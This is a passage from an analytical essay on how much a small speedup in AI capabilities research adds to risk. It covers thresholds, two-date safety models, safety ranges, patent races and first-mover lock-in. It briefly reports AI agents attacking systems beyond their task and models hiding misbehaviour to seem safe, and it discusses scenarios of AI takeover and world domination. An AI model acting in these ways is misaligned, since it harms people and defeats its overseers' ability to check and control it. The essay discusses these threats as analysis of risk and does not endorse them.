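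The expected harm would also be the same if there were no threshold and each week of lost preparation made the disaster slightly worse. An unknown threshold replaces a small, certain harm with a small chance of a large one. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell makes the general point in *Emergence and Incremental Probability* (2022) that if we have no idea where the thresholds are, and no special reason to think we are far from them, the expected value of one contribution equals the average value per contribution.

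A critic who claims that a speedup matters more than average needs evidence that the threshold is near. Suppose a researcher learns that the safeguard will take effect at some point in the four weeks before the capability is due. The chance that a week's speedup is pivotal then rises from 1 in 104 to 1 in 4. But the two years contain 26 four-week periods, and the week makes no difference if the safeguard arrives in any of the other 25. Before learning anything, the researcher therefore has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the period where the week matters, and 1/26 × 1/4 is 1/104 again. The 1 in 104 estimate already includes the possibility that the threshold is near, so raising it because the threshold might be near counts that possibility twice.

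The evidence also has to be about the gap between the two dates, not just how soon dangerous AI will arrive. If dangerous AI is one year away and the safeguard is ten years away, the safeguard will be too late even with an extra week.

How quickly the chance of a speedup being pivotal falls depends on how well the gap between the safeguard and the danger can be predicted. Suppose the gap follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 weeks, so a forecast has about a two in three chance of being within 30 weeks of the truth. If the safeguard and the danger are expected to arrive together, a week's speedup has about a 1 in 75 chance of being pivotal. If the safeguard is expected 60 weeks before the danger, the chance is about 1 in 540, and with a lead of 90 weeks it is about 1 in 6,400. The chance falls in much the same way if the danger is expected first. Claiming that a speedup comes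 near a threshold therefore requires separate evidence, and evidence can just as easily show that the speedup matters less than average.

### Budolfson's buffers

Budolfson argued that we usually have evidence that we are far from a threshold. He imagined Richard, who sells between 14,000 and 16,000 paper T-shirts every month. Richard has always printed 20,000 and would print 25,000 only if he sold more than 18,000. A customer who knows this can be almost sure that one more purchase won't lead to a larger print run. The chance that it will is far below 1 in 5,000, so the expected effect is far less than one extra T-shirt.

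Budolfson thought the meat trade was similar. Shops and wholesalers throw some meat away or sell it to makers of pet food, and these buffers at each stage can absorb the effect of one purchase before it reaches a farm. He stressed that the buffers don't have to be large as long as they are reliable. A voter who knows that one candidate has a comfortable lead can be confident that their vote won't decide the election, even if the lead isn't enormous.

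Kagan had already allowed for this kind of knowledge. If a trustworthy caller told him that the shop ordered chickens in batches of 25 and that other people would buy exactly 66 that day, he could buy the 67th without causing more chickens to be raised. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much people know.

McMullen and Halteman (2018), in *Against Inefficacy Objections*, answered that shoppers can know that buffers exist without knowing how close they are to a threshold. Some buffers run down and are refilled. An egg producer might restock a warehouse only when it is nearly empty, so that most sales trigger nothing and one triggers a whole shipment, as with Kagan's butcher and his crates. Other buffers are a constant amount of waste, because a firm may find it cheaper to throw away some chickens than to track every one, and that amount stays the same whether or not a shopper buys another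 chicken.

In a related reply, Hedden argued in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that buffers space thresholds further apart without removing them, so an individual purchase makes a difference less often but may make a larger one when it does. A shopper would need detailed evidence about both the thresholds and total sales to conclude that the expected effect is close to zero. We have that evidence about Richard only because Budolfson included it in his example.

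Hedden asked more broadly whether consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, permits what he calls exceptional acts, which would make things worse if most people did them even though no single one seems to matter. He concluded that it generally forbids them. One exception is that someone with good evidence of being nowhere near a threshold may be free to act. Another is an imaginary case with infinitely many people, where disaster follows only if infinitely many of them flip a switch, so no single person can make the difference. He also pointed out that an act's expected effect can be far below the average effect and still be too harmful. If one chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred, buying one is wrong even if the expected increase is only a hundredth of a chicken.

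Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022) gave the most precise reply in *Counting Your Chickens*. They accepted Budolfson's criticism that a threshold of T chickens doesn't guarantee each purchase a 1 in T chance of reaching it. But they cited an economic estimate that farms raise about 0.76 extra chickens for each extra one people buy. If slack in the supply chain blocked nine out of ten demand signals, it would reduce the effect of a million purchases by the same proportion as the expected effect of one. The 0.76 estimate, which applies to large numbers of purchases, shows no such loss.

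Their result limits how far a single purchase can fall below the average:

effect of one purchase ≥ average effect of many − b × t.

Here t measures how precisely the shopper can predict total sales. It is roughly the probability that sales fall in the most likely range one million chickens wide. In a batch of a million purchases, each adds at most b extra chickens on average. If the sales forecast has a standard deviation of 10 million chickens, t is 0.04. If b is 2, the minimum effect is 0.76 − 2 × 0.04, or 0.68 chickens. A purchase can have a negligible effect only if the shopper knows far more about total sales than real shoppers do, or if large changes in demand also have little effect. This is still debated, and *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding* calls attempts like this to show that individual vegans make a difference unsuccessful or at best inconclusive.

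### Training runs and release calendars

AI developers have buffers too. Suppose a lab starts a large training run every 26 weeks. If a method's finishing date is unrelated to the schedule, finishing two weeks early has a 2 in 26 chance of getting it into a run it would otherwise have missed, in which case it reaches a model 26 weeks sooner. The average gain is 2/26 × 26 = 2 weeks, so the schedule makes gains less frequent but larger, without reducing the average.

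The same is true of the risk. If the whole gain carries through to the date of the dangerous capability, a 26-week shift has a 1 in 4 chance of putting the capability ahead of the safeguard. The shift itself has a 1 in 13 chance of happening, so the overall chance is 1 in 52. Without any schedule, a two-week shift would have the same chance, 2 in 104.

Release calendars can work in the same way. If a company launches models only at fixed events, finishing a model two weeks early usually won't change its launch date, but occasionally it lets the company launch at the previous event. In either case, the company's own researchers get the model two weeks earlier if they start using it as soon as it is ready.

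Budolfson's objection seems stronger here than in the chicken market, because people in a lab often know the schedule. If an engineer's method will be ready in four weeks for a run that starts in ten, the engineer, much like Richard's customers, can be fairly sure that finishing two weeks sooner won't make a difference by getting the method into an earlier run. But an engineer whose method would be ready one week after the run starts knows that finishing two weeks sooner will probably save half a year.

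A lab can also build slack into its schedule. If managers plan for every method to be ready well before the run, few methods will finish close to the deadline. Hedden considered whether producers might keep demand away from the thresholds in this way, and thought this unlikely in farming because no single producer controls world output. A lab does control its own schedule. Even so, the time saved may still be useful, since the engineer can start on another method, or the managers can bring the run forward if everything is ready early.

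Some buffers do absorb speedups. When none of the software can run until a data centre opens, saving a week on one method, or even on every method, makes no difference. One way to tell whether a buffer is like this is to imagine many speedups happening together. If the critical date still wouldn't move, the buffer absorbs them. If it would move a long way, at least some of the individual speedups must have a chance of moving it.

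An estimate of pass-through, such as Lifland's, should already include these losses, so reducing it again because most speedups have no effect on the date would count the losses twice.

### Tiny chances and tiny differences

In a survey of the debate, Nefsky doubted that we can rely on expected value, arguing that either the chance that one person makes a difference or the difference itself is extremely small. Chappell replied in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) that the argument about small chances, which drew on Budolfson, works only if people's behaviour is stable or otherwise easy to predict. When social movements are urging people to eat less meat, a shopper can't be so sure that the thresholds will stay far away. AI progress is at least as hard to predict. Forecasters who had put the chance of the recent acceleration below 4 per cent can hardly estimate the gap between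 two future events to within a few weeks.

For small differences, Nefsky used a case in which a thousand torturers each add a fifth of a barely perceptible amount to one victim's pain and get a back massage in return. If the massage outweighs the pain each one adds, expected-value reasoning seems to justify what every torturer does.

Chappell answered that if each massage outweighs the pain it causes, then a thousand massages outweigh all the pain. He thought the example was troubling because it suggests that many small pleasures could justify one person's agony, and not really because of whether individuals make a difference. He added that a tiny increase in pain could outweigh a massage if the increase lasted for decades. Someone who thinks a small speedup is harmless because it adds so little risk would likewise have to compare that risk with what the speedup achieves.

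An hour more or less may matter even if safety depends on preparation that improves gradually. Barnett, in *No Free Lunch*, argues against the kind of reasoning that would dismiss so small a difference. In the example, ten thousand thirsty travellers stand on a staircase, one to a step, and each has a canteen. The canteen on the first step contains one drop of water, the one on the second contains two, and so on up to 10,000.

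A single drop must sometimes affect someone's suffering. If it never did, the traveller at the bottom could move to the top and gain almost a full pint, while everyone else moved down one step without suffering more. Total suffering would fall, even though each step would still have one traveller and the same canteen. That can't happen if the travellers are all alike. By the same reasoning, if thousands of hours of preparation make people safer, at least some of the individual hours must do so too.

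Another of Nefsky's objections concerns how we should judge the person who acts. She imagines Ms Lavish, who takes her SUV for a pleasure drive most Sundays, and Ms Green, who lives frugally and occasionally drives to the woods. If a trip by each produces the same emissions and pleasure, and the alternatives are equally good, anyone judging by expected value must condemn both trips or neither. Nefsky thinks it too strict to condemn Green's trip, and prefers a duty to keep one's emissions low enough over time. One could similarly excuse a usually cautious researcher for a single paper that advances capabilities. But that is a judgement about the researcher, and the paper's expected harm is the same whoever writes it.

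### Ignoring very small probabilities

Hedden notes that an expected-value calculation has no minimum probability, because a large enough effect can make up for any small chance. This applies to a chance of 1 in 1,750, and also to one in a million. Such chances may feel too small to bother with, but that feeling is poor evidence that they are. Isaacs and colleagues point to psychological research showing that people often round small probabilities down to zero when they judge by intuition.

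With a fixed cut-off, the answer also depends on how we divide up the work. Suppose we ignore every chance below one in a million. In the safeguard example, we would then count only shifts in the critical date of more than about 63 seconds. A week's speedup counts, but each second of that week has only about a 1 in 63 million chance of being pivotal, so we would count the week while ignoring every second in it.

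A better reason to be wary of very small probabilities is that people often have no basis for estimating them. Suppose someone claims that a blog post will decide the fate of trillions of future people, and a listener puts the chance at one in a billion. Multiplying that chance by the number of people makes the post look enormously important, but the listener can't tell one in a billion from one in a trillion. The 1 in 104 doesn't have this problem, because it comes from counting the weeks in which the safeguard might arrive.

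Other parts of the safeguard calculation are closer to guesswork, including the chance that the two events fall in the same two years and how much of the speedup reaches the critical date. A cut-off doesn't improve these guesses. If several are wrong in the same direction, the result could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, whether it is one in a thousand or one in a million.

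## Less time for safety work before a critical capability arrives

In the safeguard example, the capability had a fixed date and only the safeguard's date was unknown. In practice, nobody knows when a critical capability will arrive or when researchers will have safety methods good enough to handle it.

### Two uncertain dates

Call the date of the capability C and the date when adequate safety methods are ready S. The gap between them is G = C − S, so a positive gap means that the methods are ready in time. If someone's work brings the capability forward by s and the safety date stays where it was, the capability now comes first in every case where the gap was smaller than s. The added risk is the chance that the gap was between zero and s. For a small s, this is about

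s × f(0),

where f(0) is the probability density of a tie, a measure of how likely the two dates are to fall close together.

Suppose our forecast of the gap is a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. If we expect a tie on average, the density at a tie is f(0) = 1/(3√(2π)), or 0.133 per year. A month's speedup then adds about 0.133/12, or 1.1 percentage points, to the chance that the capability comes first. If we expect the dates to be six years apart, a tie is two standard deviations from the middle of the curve. The density there is lower by a factor of e², about 7.4, so the month adds only 0.15 points.

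| When we expect safety methods to be ready | Chance that the capability comes first | Added by a one-month speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years before the capability | 2.3% | 0.15 points |
| 3 years before | 16% | 0.7 points |
| At the same time | 50% | 1.1 points |
| 3 years after | 84% | 0.7 points |
| 6 years after | 97.7% | 0.15 points |

A month therefore matters most when the outcome is in doubt, and little when safety is far ahead or hopelessly behind.

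The month in this calculation is how much earlier the critical date arrives, after accounting for pass-through. Christiano guessed that his work had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. If the safety work and the capability are expected on the same date, three days add about 0.11 percentage points, or roughly 1 in 900, to the risk that the capability comes first. This doesn't count anything the same work did for safety.

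The effect of losing a month also depends on how sure we are about when safety work will be ready. Someone who expects it to be six years late, with a standard deviation of six years, should expect a lost month to lower the chance that it's ready in time by 0.34 percentage points. That is more than twice the effect with a standard deviation of three years. A confident pessimist or optimist has less reason to worry about one small speedup than an unsure one does.

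The model's weakest assumption is that safety methods become adequate on a particular day. They are more likely to improve gradually, so being a little late is dangerous but not always fatal. Gradual improvement has much the same effect as widening the bell curve. With a standard deviation of five years, losing a month lowers the chance that safety methods are ready in time by 0.7 percentage points when we expect a tie and by 0.3 points when we expect a six-year gap, so the effect depends less on the expected gap.

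### Carlsmith's safety range

A single safety date also ignores that methods which work on one generation of AI may fail on the next. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, allows for this in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025). He describes each developer as having a "capability frontier", the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far, and a "safety range", which extends up to the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. Development is safe as long as the frontier stays inside the range.

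Three things help to keep AI capabilities within the range that developers can handle safely. Safety progress extends that range, risk evaluation shows where it ends, and capability restraint is the ability to stop before that point. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where some surfaces are covered in slime that gives off poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly and a weak torch to find it, and they need to be able to stand still until the way ahead is clear.

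In this picture, each level of capability has its own gap between when safety methods are ready and when developers reach that level. Suppose the gaps for the next three levels are 14 months, five months and one month. A two-month speedup cuts the first two gaps to 12 months and three months, and nothing goes wrong at those levels, but developers now reach the third level a month before its safety methods are ready. The harm can therefore come years after the speedup, following a long period when everything seemed fine.

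The speedup makes no difference if the developers can tell that the third level isn't safe yet and are willing to wait a month. The two-date model leaves out this possibility. If there is an even chance that developers would notice the problem and wait, the 1.1 points fall to about 0.55.

This point supports the replaceability defence but relies on other people's caution. Carlsmith notes that one developer may be careful and good at judging risk while another is neither, and that each may take more risks for fear of the other getting ahead. He also lists ways the model is too simple. For example, AI ability has many dimensions, and a developer that could build a system safely may still choose to build it unsafely.

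### Less time at each level

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses Carlsmith's model to argue that countries shouldn't race to build artificial general intelligence. Part of the argument is that much safety research helps developers decide when to stop. This research includes testing models for dangerous abilities, forecasting progress and checking whether a model has hidden goals. It is worth much less to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop. Methods for getting safe work out of a model that might be hostile are also of limited use without restraint, since most of the researchers who develop them expect them to fail above some level of capability.

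If racing makes AI development twice as fast, newer systems replace each generation of AI in half the time, so researchers have half as long to learn from it and use it in their work. They would then be expected to make less safety progress at each level of capability, and less in total by the time AI reaches a dangerous level.

If researchers spend a year at each of five capability levels before reaching a dangerous one, they have 60 months for safety work. Doubling the speed of progress would leave them 30. A single early discovery that brings the next level forward by a month and changes nothing else would leave them 59, because they would spend 11 months at the current level and still spend 12 at each of the other four. The argument against racing therefore applies to a single speedup too, but the loss is far smaller.

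Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say this holds if all else is equal. A company in a hurry could in principle double its safety staff to make up for the lost time. They expect the reverse, because fierce competition gives companies a reason to assign most of their people and AI systems to capabilities.

### Whether safety work speeds up too

So far we have assumed that safety work will be ready on the same date even if the capability arrives sooner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the case against this assumption before arguing for their own view. Results from weak models often don't carry over to strong ones, so safety researchers may need more capable systems before they can make much progress. Capable systems could also do some of the research themselves. For alignment (making AI systems act as their designers intend), OpenAI once planned to build an automated researcher about as good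 as a human and then use it to align stronger systems.

We can add this to the formula. If a speedup of s also brings the safety date forward by a share q of s, the gap shrinks by only (1 − q) × s, and the added risk is

(1 − q) × s × f(0).

When q is 0.6, a one-month speedup causes a loss of 0.44 points instead of 1.1. The loss is zero when q is 1, and the speedup improves safety when q is above 1.

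A rough estimate of q depends on which month safety researchers lose. Suppose their rate of progress depends only on how good the available models are. If the next model and every later one arrive a month early, researchers lose a month with today's model but have as long as before with each of its successors. If better models make research ten times faster near the critical date, losing a month now is equivalent to losing about three days then. That makes q equal to 0.9 and cuts the added risk to 0.11 points.

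Amodei (2026) makes essentially the same argument about the past in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He says that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception, so using them to study the dangers of later systems was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, losing a month before 2023 did very little harm to safety research, which supports people who defend their early work on RLHF.

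Some kinds of preparation depend more on how much time passes than on how good the models are. Governments need time to pass laws, and new researchers need years of training. If all AI development happens a month earlier, this preparation loses its last month, when it would have been furthest along, and better models do little to replace it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several problems that machine learning alone won't solve, including keeping powerful AI away from people who would misuse it and reaching an agreement between the United States and China that makes a preventive war less likely. They accept that AI could help a little, for instance by improving political discussion.

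Amodei wants more time partly so that the public can decide how to use the technology, and a pause in 2023 would have provided some of that time. He has therefore shown that early speedups do little harm to experiments on models, but not that they do little harm overall.

Better models also help only if researchers can use them before the next step. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes a "safety windfall" once developers have a system capable of general intelligence but haven't yet deployed it widely. Researchers make very rapid progress for a few weeks or months because they can test the real system. Progress stays fast for perhaps another year, then slows as the easier problems run out. Bostrom concludes that a small change in the length of this pre-deployment pause probably matters more than an equal change in the years before it.

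Bostrom assumes this schedule, and nobody has measured it. If it is roughly right, an early discovery that brings the whole sequence forward by a month does less damage than pressure that cuts a three-month pause to two. Without a pause, most of the windfall never arrives, so people who expect better models to rescue safety research are also relying on someone to pause.

Chan and colleagues considered whether safety or capabilities research gains more when AI does the research, and left the question open. There is little data even on whether AI tools raise the productivity of safety teams as much as other teams. They suggested that safety work may be harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure. Tests can show that a model is faster or more accurate, but a model that has learned to hide its misbehaviour can appear safer when it is not.

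Faster research could also produce defensive capabilities before dangerous ones. Chan and colleagues gave the example of AI that predicts when and how attackers will strike. If developing this is easier to automate than developing AI that helps people make biological weapons, faster research would leave defenders better prepared at each stage. They were also unsure whether institutions could keep up with faster progress, although rapid change could push governments to act.

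If AI speeds up capabilities research only modestly more than safety research, a critical capability could arrive before the safety methods for it, even if the methods would otherwise have come first. Suppose that, at the old pace, the capability is 36 months away and the methods are 30 months away. If AI doubles the speed of capabilities research but makes safety research only 1.5 times as fast, the capability arrives in 18 months and the methods in 20.

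To find out whether something like this is happening, Chan and colleagues proposed that companies compare how well AI performs on the two kinds of research task. Companies could also ask staff in safety and pretraining teams how much time AI saves them. Such surveys are easy to run, but people are not very good at judging their own productivity. Until there are better figures, setting q close to 1 and leaving it at zero are equally hard to justify.

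### The last date for effective action

Safety methods that are ready on the day a critical capability arrives may still be too late, because developers have to adopt them first. *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argued that the date to plan around is the point of no return, when people trying to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so. That point could come years before AI is powerful enough to take control of anything.

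He described three ways this could happen. In the first, a company has safely contained a superhuman system, but nobody knows how to align it. Other developers are about to finish their own and can't be persuaded of the danger in time. In the second, weaker AI systems spread through the economy and make so much money that slowing down becomes politically impossible. In the third, AI that is good at little except persuasion leaves public debate so divided that nobody can get governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously.

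In the two-date model, the time developers need to adopt a new method makes the deadline for safety work earlier. If adoption takes a year, a six-year margin becomes five years. The chance of being too late then rises from 2.3 to 4.8 per cent, and a one-month speedup in AI research adds 0.28 percentage points to that chance instead of 0.15. People who think safety is comfortably ahead therefore have the most reason to check how long adoption takes. For those who already expect safety work to be six years late, the earlier deadline makes a one-month speedup matter even less.

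A speedup can also bring the deadline forward without changing when the critical capability arrives. In Kokotajlo's second case, the deadline depends on how soon companies and their customers come to rely on the income from AI. Releasing a popular product three months early could bring that reliance forward by the full three months, even if it barely moves the date of dangerous AI. An estimate of how much of the speedup passes through to the capability would miss this effect.

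Kokotajlo allowed that influence may decline over several years rather than all at once. The decline may already have begun. If the decline is gradual, each month of speedup slightly shortens the period in which action still works well, even though there is no single deadline.

### How much time is enough

The time lost to a small speedup matters more if a year or two would be enough to make AI much safer. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used it to advance alignment. He changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over much of the internet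 within six to 12 months.

The AI Futures Project thinks a year or two is far too little time. Lifland wrote in December, in response to Amodei's second essay on the subject, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The group doesn't believe anyone is a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI doing part of the work. It had already proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios reported in *First look* (2026).

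The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Amodei's September claim was about greatly reducing the risk and Lifland's was about making it very small. In the two-date model with a standard deviation of three years and an expected tie, one year of delay cuts the risk from 50 to 37 per cent. Two years cut it in half, to 25 per cent, but getting down to 1 per cent takes about seven years.

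They seem to differ about the starting point. If safety work is on course to be six years late, a two-year delay reduces the risk only from 97.7 to 91 per cent, and reducing it to 1 per cent takes a 13-year delay. Neither side has published a calculation of this kind. Their disagreement is about how hard alignment is, which nobody knows.

How much time safety work needs depends partly on who does it. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, points out that human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, so they will need a very long time if the problem is hard and they have to solve it themselves. Some people doubt that today's humans can solve it at all, and would rather use a pause to develop ways of making people more intelligent. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade if it depends on changing biological brains.

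Automated researchers could need far less time to do safety work, which is one reason Carlsmith wants to make them safe enough to use. But he stresses that the time available still matters even if AI does nearly all the work. Faster researchers get more done each day, so once they are in use, a speedup of a few days could mean losing more safety research than a speedup of several weeks does now.

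Older estimates put a much lower value on time. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) guessed that superintelligent AI built that year would have about a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. At that rate, solving the problem would take about 50 years, and each month of research would lower the risk by about 0.08 points, roughly a thirteenth of the figure for an expected tie in the two-date model. The estimate is so much lower because it spreads progress evenly over the 50 years, while the two-date model assumes that a few particular years probably decide the outcome.

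The 2022 estimate was explicitly very uncertain, and fewer people worked on alignment at the time. The report also argued that research becomes more relevant as the critical date approaches, because researchers can be more confident they are studying the right kind of system. This suggests that the later years are worth more than the average. Carlsmith thinks it would be quite easy to lower the risk by between 0.1 and one point a year for at least the first few years of a delay. He gives this range as the minimum reduction that would justify waiting, not as his best guess at what a year would achieve.

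Anyone who accepts Amodei's view of what an extra year could do has to take small speedups fairly seriously. If that year would lower the risk by 12 percentage points, bringing the critical date forward by a month would raise the risk by one point on average. If the AI Futures Project is right that safety is many years behind, and nobody slows down, one more month hardly changes the odds. Its more pessimistic view therefore gives a weaker case against a single small speedup. But if its campaign succeeded and six years of slowdown let safety catch up with capabilities, each month would lower the risk by an average of 1.1 points.

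## When a small lead decides who wins

A speedup can also change who gets a result first. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone, and on the same day Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of a similar invention. If Bell had never lived, the world would still have had the telephone at about the same time. But Bell got the patent, and the company built on it dominated American telephony for about a century.

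The replaceability defence may be right that the same result would have arrived anyway, but it leaves out that someone else would have had it first. If being first brings a lasting benefit, known as a first-mover advantage, the effect of a short replacement delay can outlast the delay by decades.

### The first date and the gap

Suppose lab A is due to reach a dangerous capability on 1 June and lab B on 1 July. If A loses six weeks, it gets there on 13 July, after B. The capability is then first reached only 30 days later than it would have been, but the gap between the labs changes by 42 days, from a 30-day lead for A to a 12-day lead for B.

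Now suppose that A keeps to its schedule and B speeds up by two weeks. A still reaches the capability on 1 June, but its lead shrinks from 30 days to 16. An engineer at B who made the speedup possible can truthfully say that A would have got there first anyway, even though the engineer's work nearly halved the time that A has the capability to itself.

If A instead publishes a method that saves every lab two weeks, the capability arrives two weeks sooner and the gap stays at 30 days. With a secret method, the replacement delay is roughly how long the employer has the method to itself. So a researcher who says rivals would have found a secret method ten weeks later has given a fairly good answer about when the capability arrives, but has also admitted to giving one company a ten-week advantage.

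### Patent races

In 1983 the economists Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole showed how a tiny lead can decide who wins a patent race. Suppose two firms each need 12 months of research, at £1 million a month, to win a patent worth £20 million, and one firm started a week before the other. If both carry on at the same pace, the later firm will spend £12 million and get nothing. Knowing this, it drops out at once. The leader stays in, because it would win even if its rival stayed too, and makes £8 million.

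Economists call this pre-emption. If the firms had started in the opposite order, the invention would have arrived at about the same time, but the other firm would have owned it until the patent expired.

The economists' model allows for luck. A discovery can come at any moment, and a firm with more experience has a better chance of making it. The follower still gives up if it sees that it is behind, has no way to get ahead, and would lose money on average by staying in. But it has a reason to continue if it can leapfrog the leader. It could do this by catching up before the leader notices how hard it is working, or by getting lucky at one stage of research that has several.

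Pre-emption can also turn a true replaceability defence into a false one. When the leader starts, a rival is ready to do the same work. Once the leader's head start has led the rival to drop out, nobody is close behind, so stopping could delay the invention by a long time.

AI development doesn't look much like such a race. Companies hide a lot of their work, a new method can put a follower ahead of the leader, and the company in second place still has products to sell. The followers also aren't dropping out. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) names more than a dozen Chinese organisations with their own models. One of them, the food-delivery company Meituan, entered the field only in June 2026.

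### Arthur's lock-in

A small lead can also last because some technologies become more useful as more people adopt them. The economist W. Brian Arthur analysed this effect, called increasing returns, in 1989. In a simple version of his model, customers arrive one at a time and choose between products A and B. Half of them get 10 units of value from A and 8 from B, and the other half get the reverse. Each earlier user of a product adds one unit to its value.

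At first, people buy whichever product they naturally prefer. But once A is three users ahead, a customer who prefers B does better with A, which now offers 8 + 3 = 11 units against B's 10, counting only A's extra users. From then on everyone buys A, an outcome Arthur called lock-in.

Until that point A's lead goes up or down by one with each customer, as if by the toss of a coin. If A is ahead by d users, its chance of reaching a lead of three before B does is

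(d + 3) / 6.

Two products that launch together each have a 50 per cent chance of winning. If A launches just early enough to sign up two customers before B is available, its chance rises to 5/6, or 83 per cent. If B has that head start instead, A's chance falls to 17 per cent. These odds don't depend on which product would be better in the long run, because customers compare only what each product offers on the day they choose.

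The effect depends heavily on how strong the increasing returns are. If each earlier user adds only a tenth of a unit, it takes a lead of 21 users to lock the market in, and a head start of two customers raises A's chance only from 50 to 55 per cent.

There are reasons to expect something similar in AI. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists several advantages of being first, such as making it harder for users to switch and getting hardware, data and research talent before they become scarce.

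ChatGPT's early launch gave OpenAI a large advantage for almost three years, which is a long time in this field, but it didn't lock in the market. According to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026), OpenAI's early start made it look unstoppable until the autumn of 2025, but then Google's models overtook its models and Google took some of OpenAI's customers. By the following spring, Anthropic had moved ahead among business customers.

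Newcomers can also win users very quickly. Gul reports that the phone maker Xiaomi released its first models in 2025, and within a year its models were processing nearly a fifth of the text on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models. Meituan's model was in the top three there by the end of the month it came out. OpenRouter's users probably find switching easier than most customers do, so this is weaker evidence about a bank that has built its software around one supplier.

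Lock-in may be more likely for methods than for companies. If every lab designs its tools and trains its staff around whichever approach works first, bringing one approach forward by a few months could settle which one the whole field uses. That effect would last even if no company kept a lead.

### A decisive strategic advantage

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages great enough to allow complete world domination. He argued that whether the leading project gets one depends largely on how its lead compares with the time an AI system takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that takes a few days and the next project is months behind, the leader will finish before anyone else begins. If it takes decades, several projects will go through it at the same time.

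Even a superintelligent system would need time to turn its ability into power over everyone else. Wu (2022) illustrates this with nuclear weapons in a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the United States tested the first bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, and the four-year lead had not given the United States control of the world. Wu adds that rivals only need to be able to resist, which usually takes less time than becoming able to dominate.

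The comparison is imperfect because atomic bombs don't help to design better bombs. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe the fear that a superintelligent system could find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missiles, or build an impenetrable missile defence. A country with such an AI would no longer have to fear nuclear retaliation. They also report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's efforts, and that others expect spies to make any advantage short-lived.

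We can put the condition in symbols. Let G be the time between the leader reaching the capability and its closest rival reaching it, and let K be the time the leader needs to turn the capability into power. The lead is decisive if

G > K,

provided that nobody finds a defence in the meantime.

Suppose two labs are expected to arrive at the same time, and the gap between them has a standard deviation of three months. A one-week speedup that stays inside one lab raises its chance of arriving first by about 3.1 percentage points. If arriving first gives a lab a decisive advantage immediately, its chance of gaining that advantage rises by the same amount. If the lab must stay ahead for three months to gain it, the week adds 1.9 points, and if it must stay ahead for nine months, the week adds only 0.04.

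In a close race, therefore, a small speedup can easily change who comes first, but the winner has only a short lead. A short lead is enough in a patent race, where the law gives everything to whoever is first, even by a day. It is enough for world domination only if the winner uses the capability very soon after getting it.

### How far apart the developers are

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 held the top place on it for about a year. After another model overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, The Decoder reported, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. (The median is per model, so a company may sometimes have overtaken itself.)

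Gaps between scores can also be converted into time. Epoch AI found that the best score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. In its figures for spring 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 159.4, Google's 156.6 and Anthropic's 156.2. At 14 points a year, Google was a little over two months behind OpenAI and Anthropic a little under three. The uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the order isn't certain, and all three companies have released stronger models since.

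China is further behind. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones on the same index by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026).

In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in tests of front-end coding, the part of a website that users see. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated this as the end of the gap. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, however, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12, as scaling01 (2026) noted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

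Kimi K3 was much further behind at hacking. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 got to step 17 on average, and the best American models got to between 28 and 29. The testers also gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models were able to run code of their own choosing in about 20 cases, and K3 in none. For anyone worried about a decisive advantage, these results matter more than those for front-end coding.

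Gaps are also hard to express. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put China's gap with the US at around 3 per cent in October, but that is a difference in performance, which could take a week or a year to close. Even the size of a gap in months depends on how it is calculated. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, models whose weights anyone can download had lagged closed ones by an average of four months and eight points. At a rate of 14 points a year, eight points would be nearly seven months.

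All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic held back its model Mythos for four months. During a delay like that, a ranking of public models makes the company look further behind than its researchers are.

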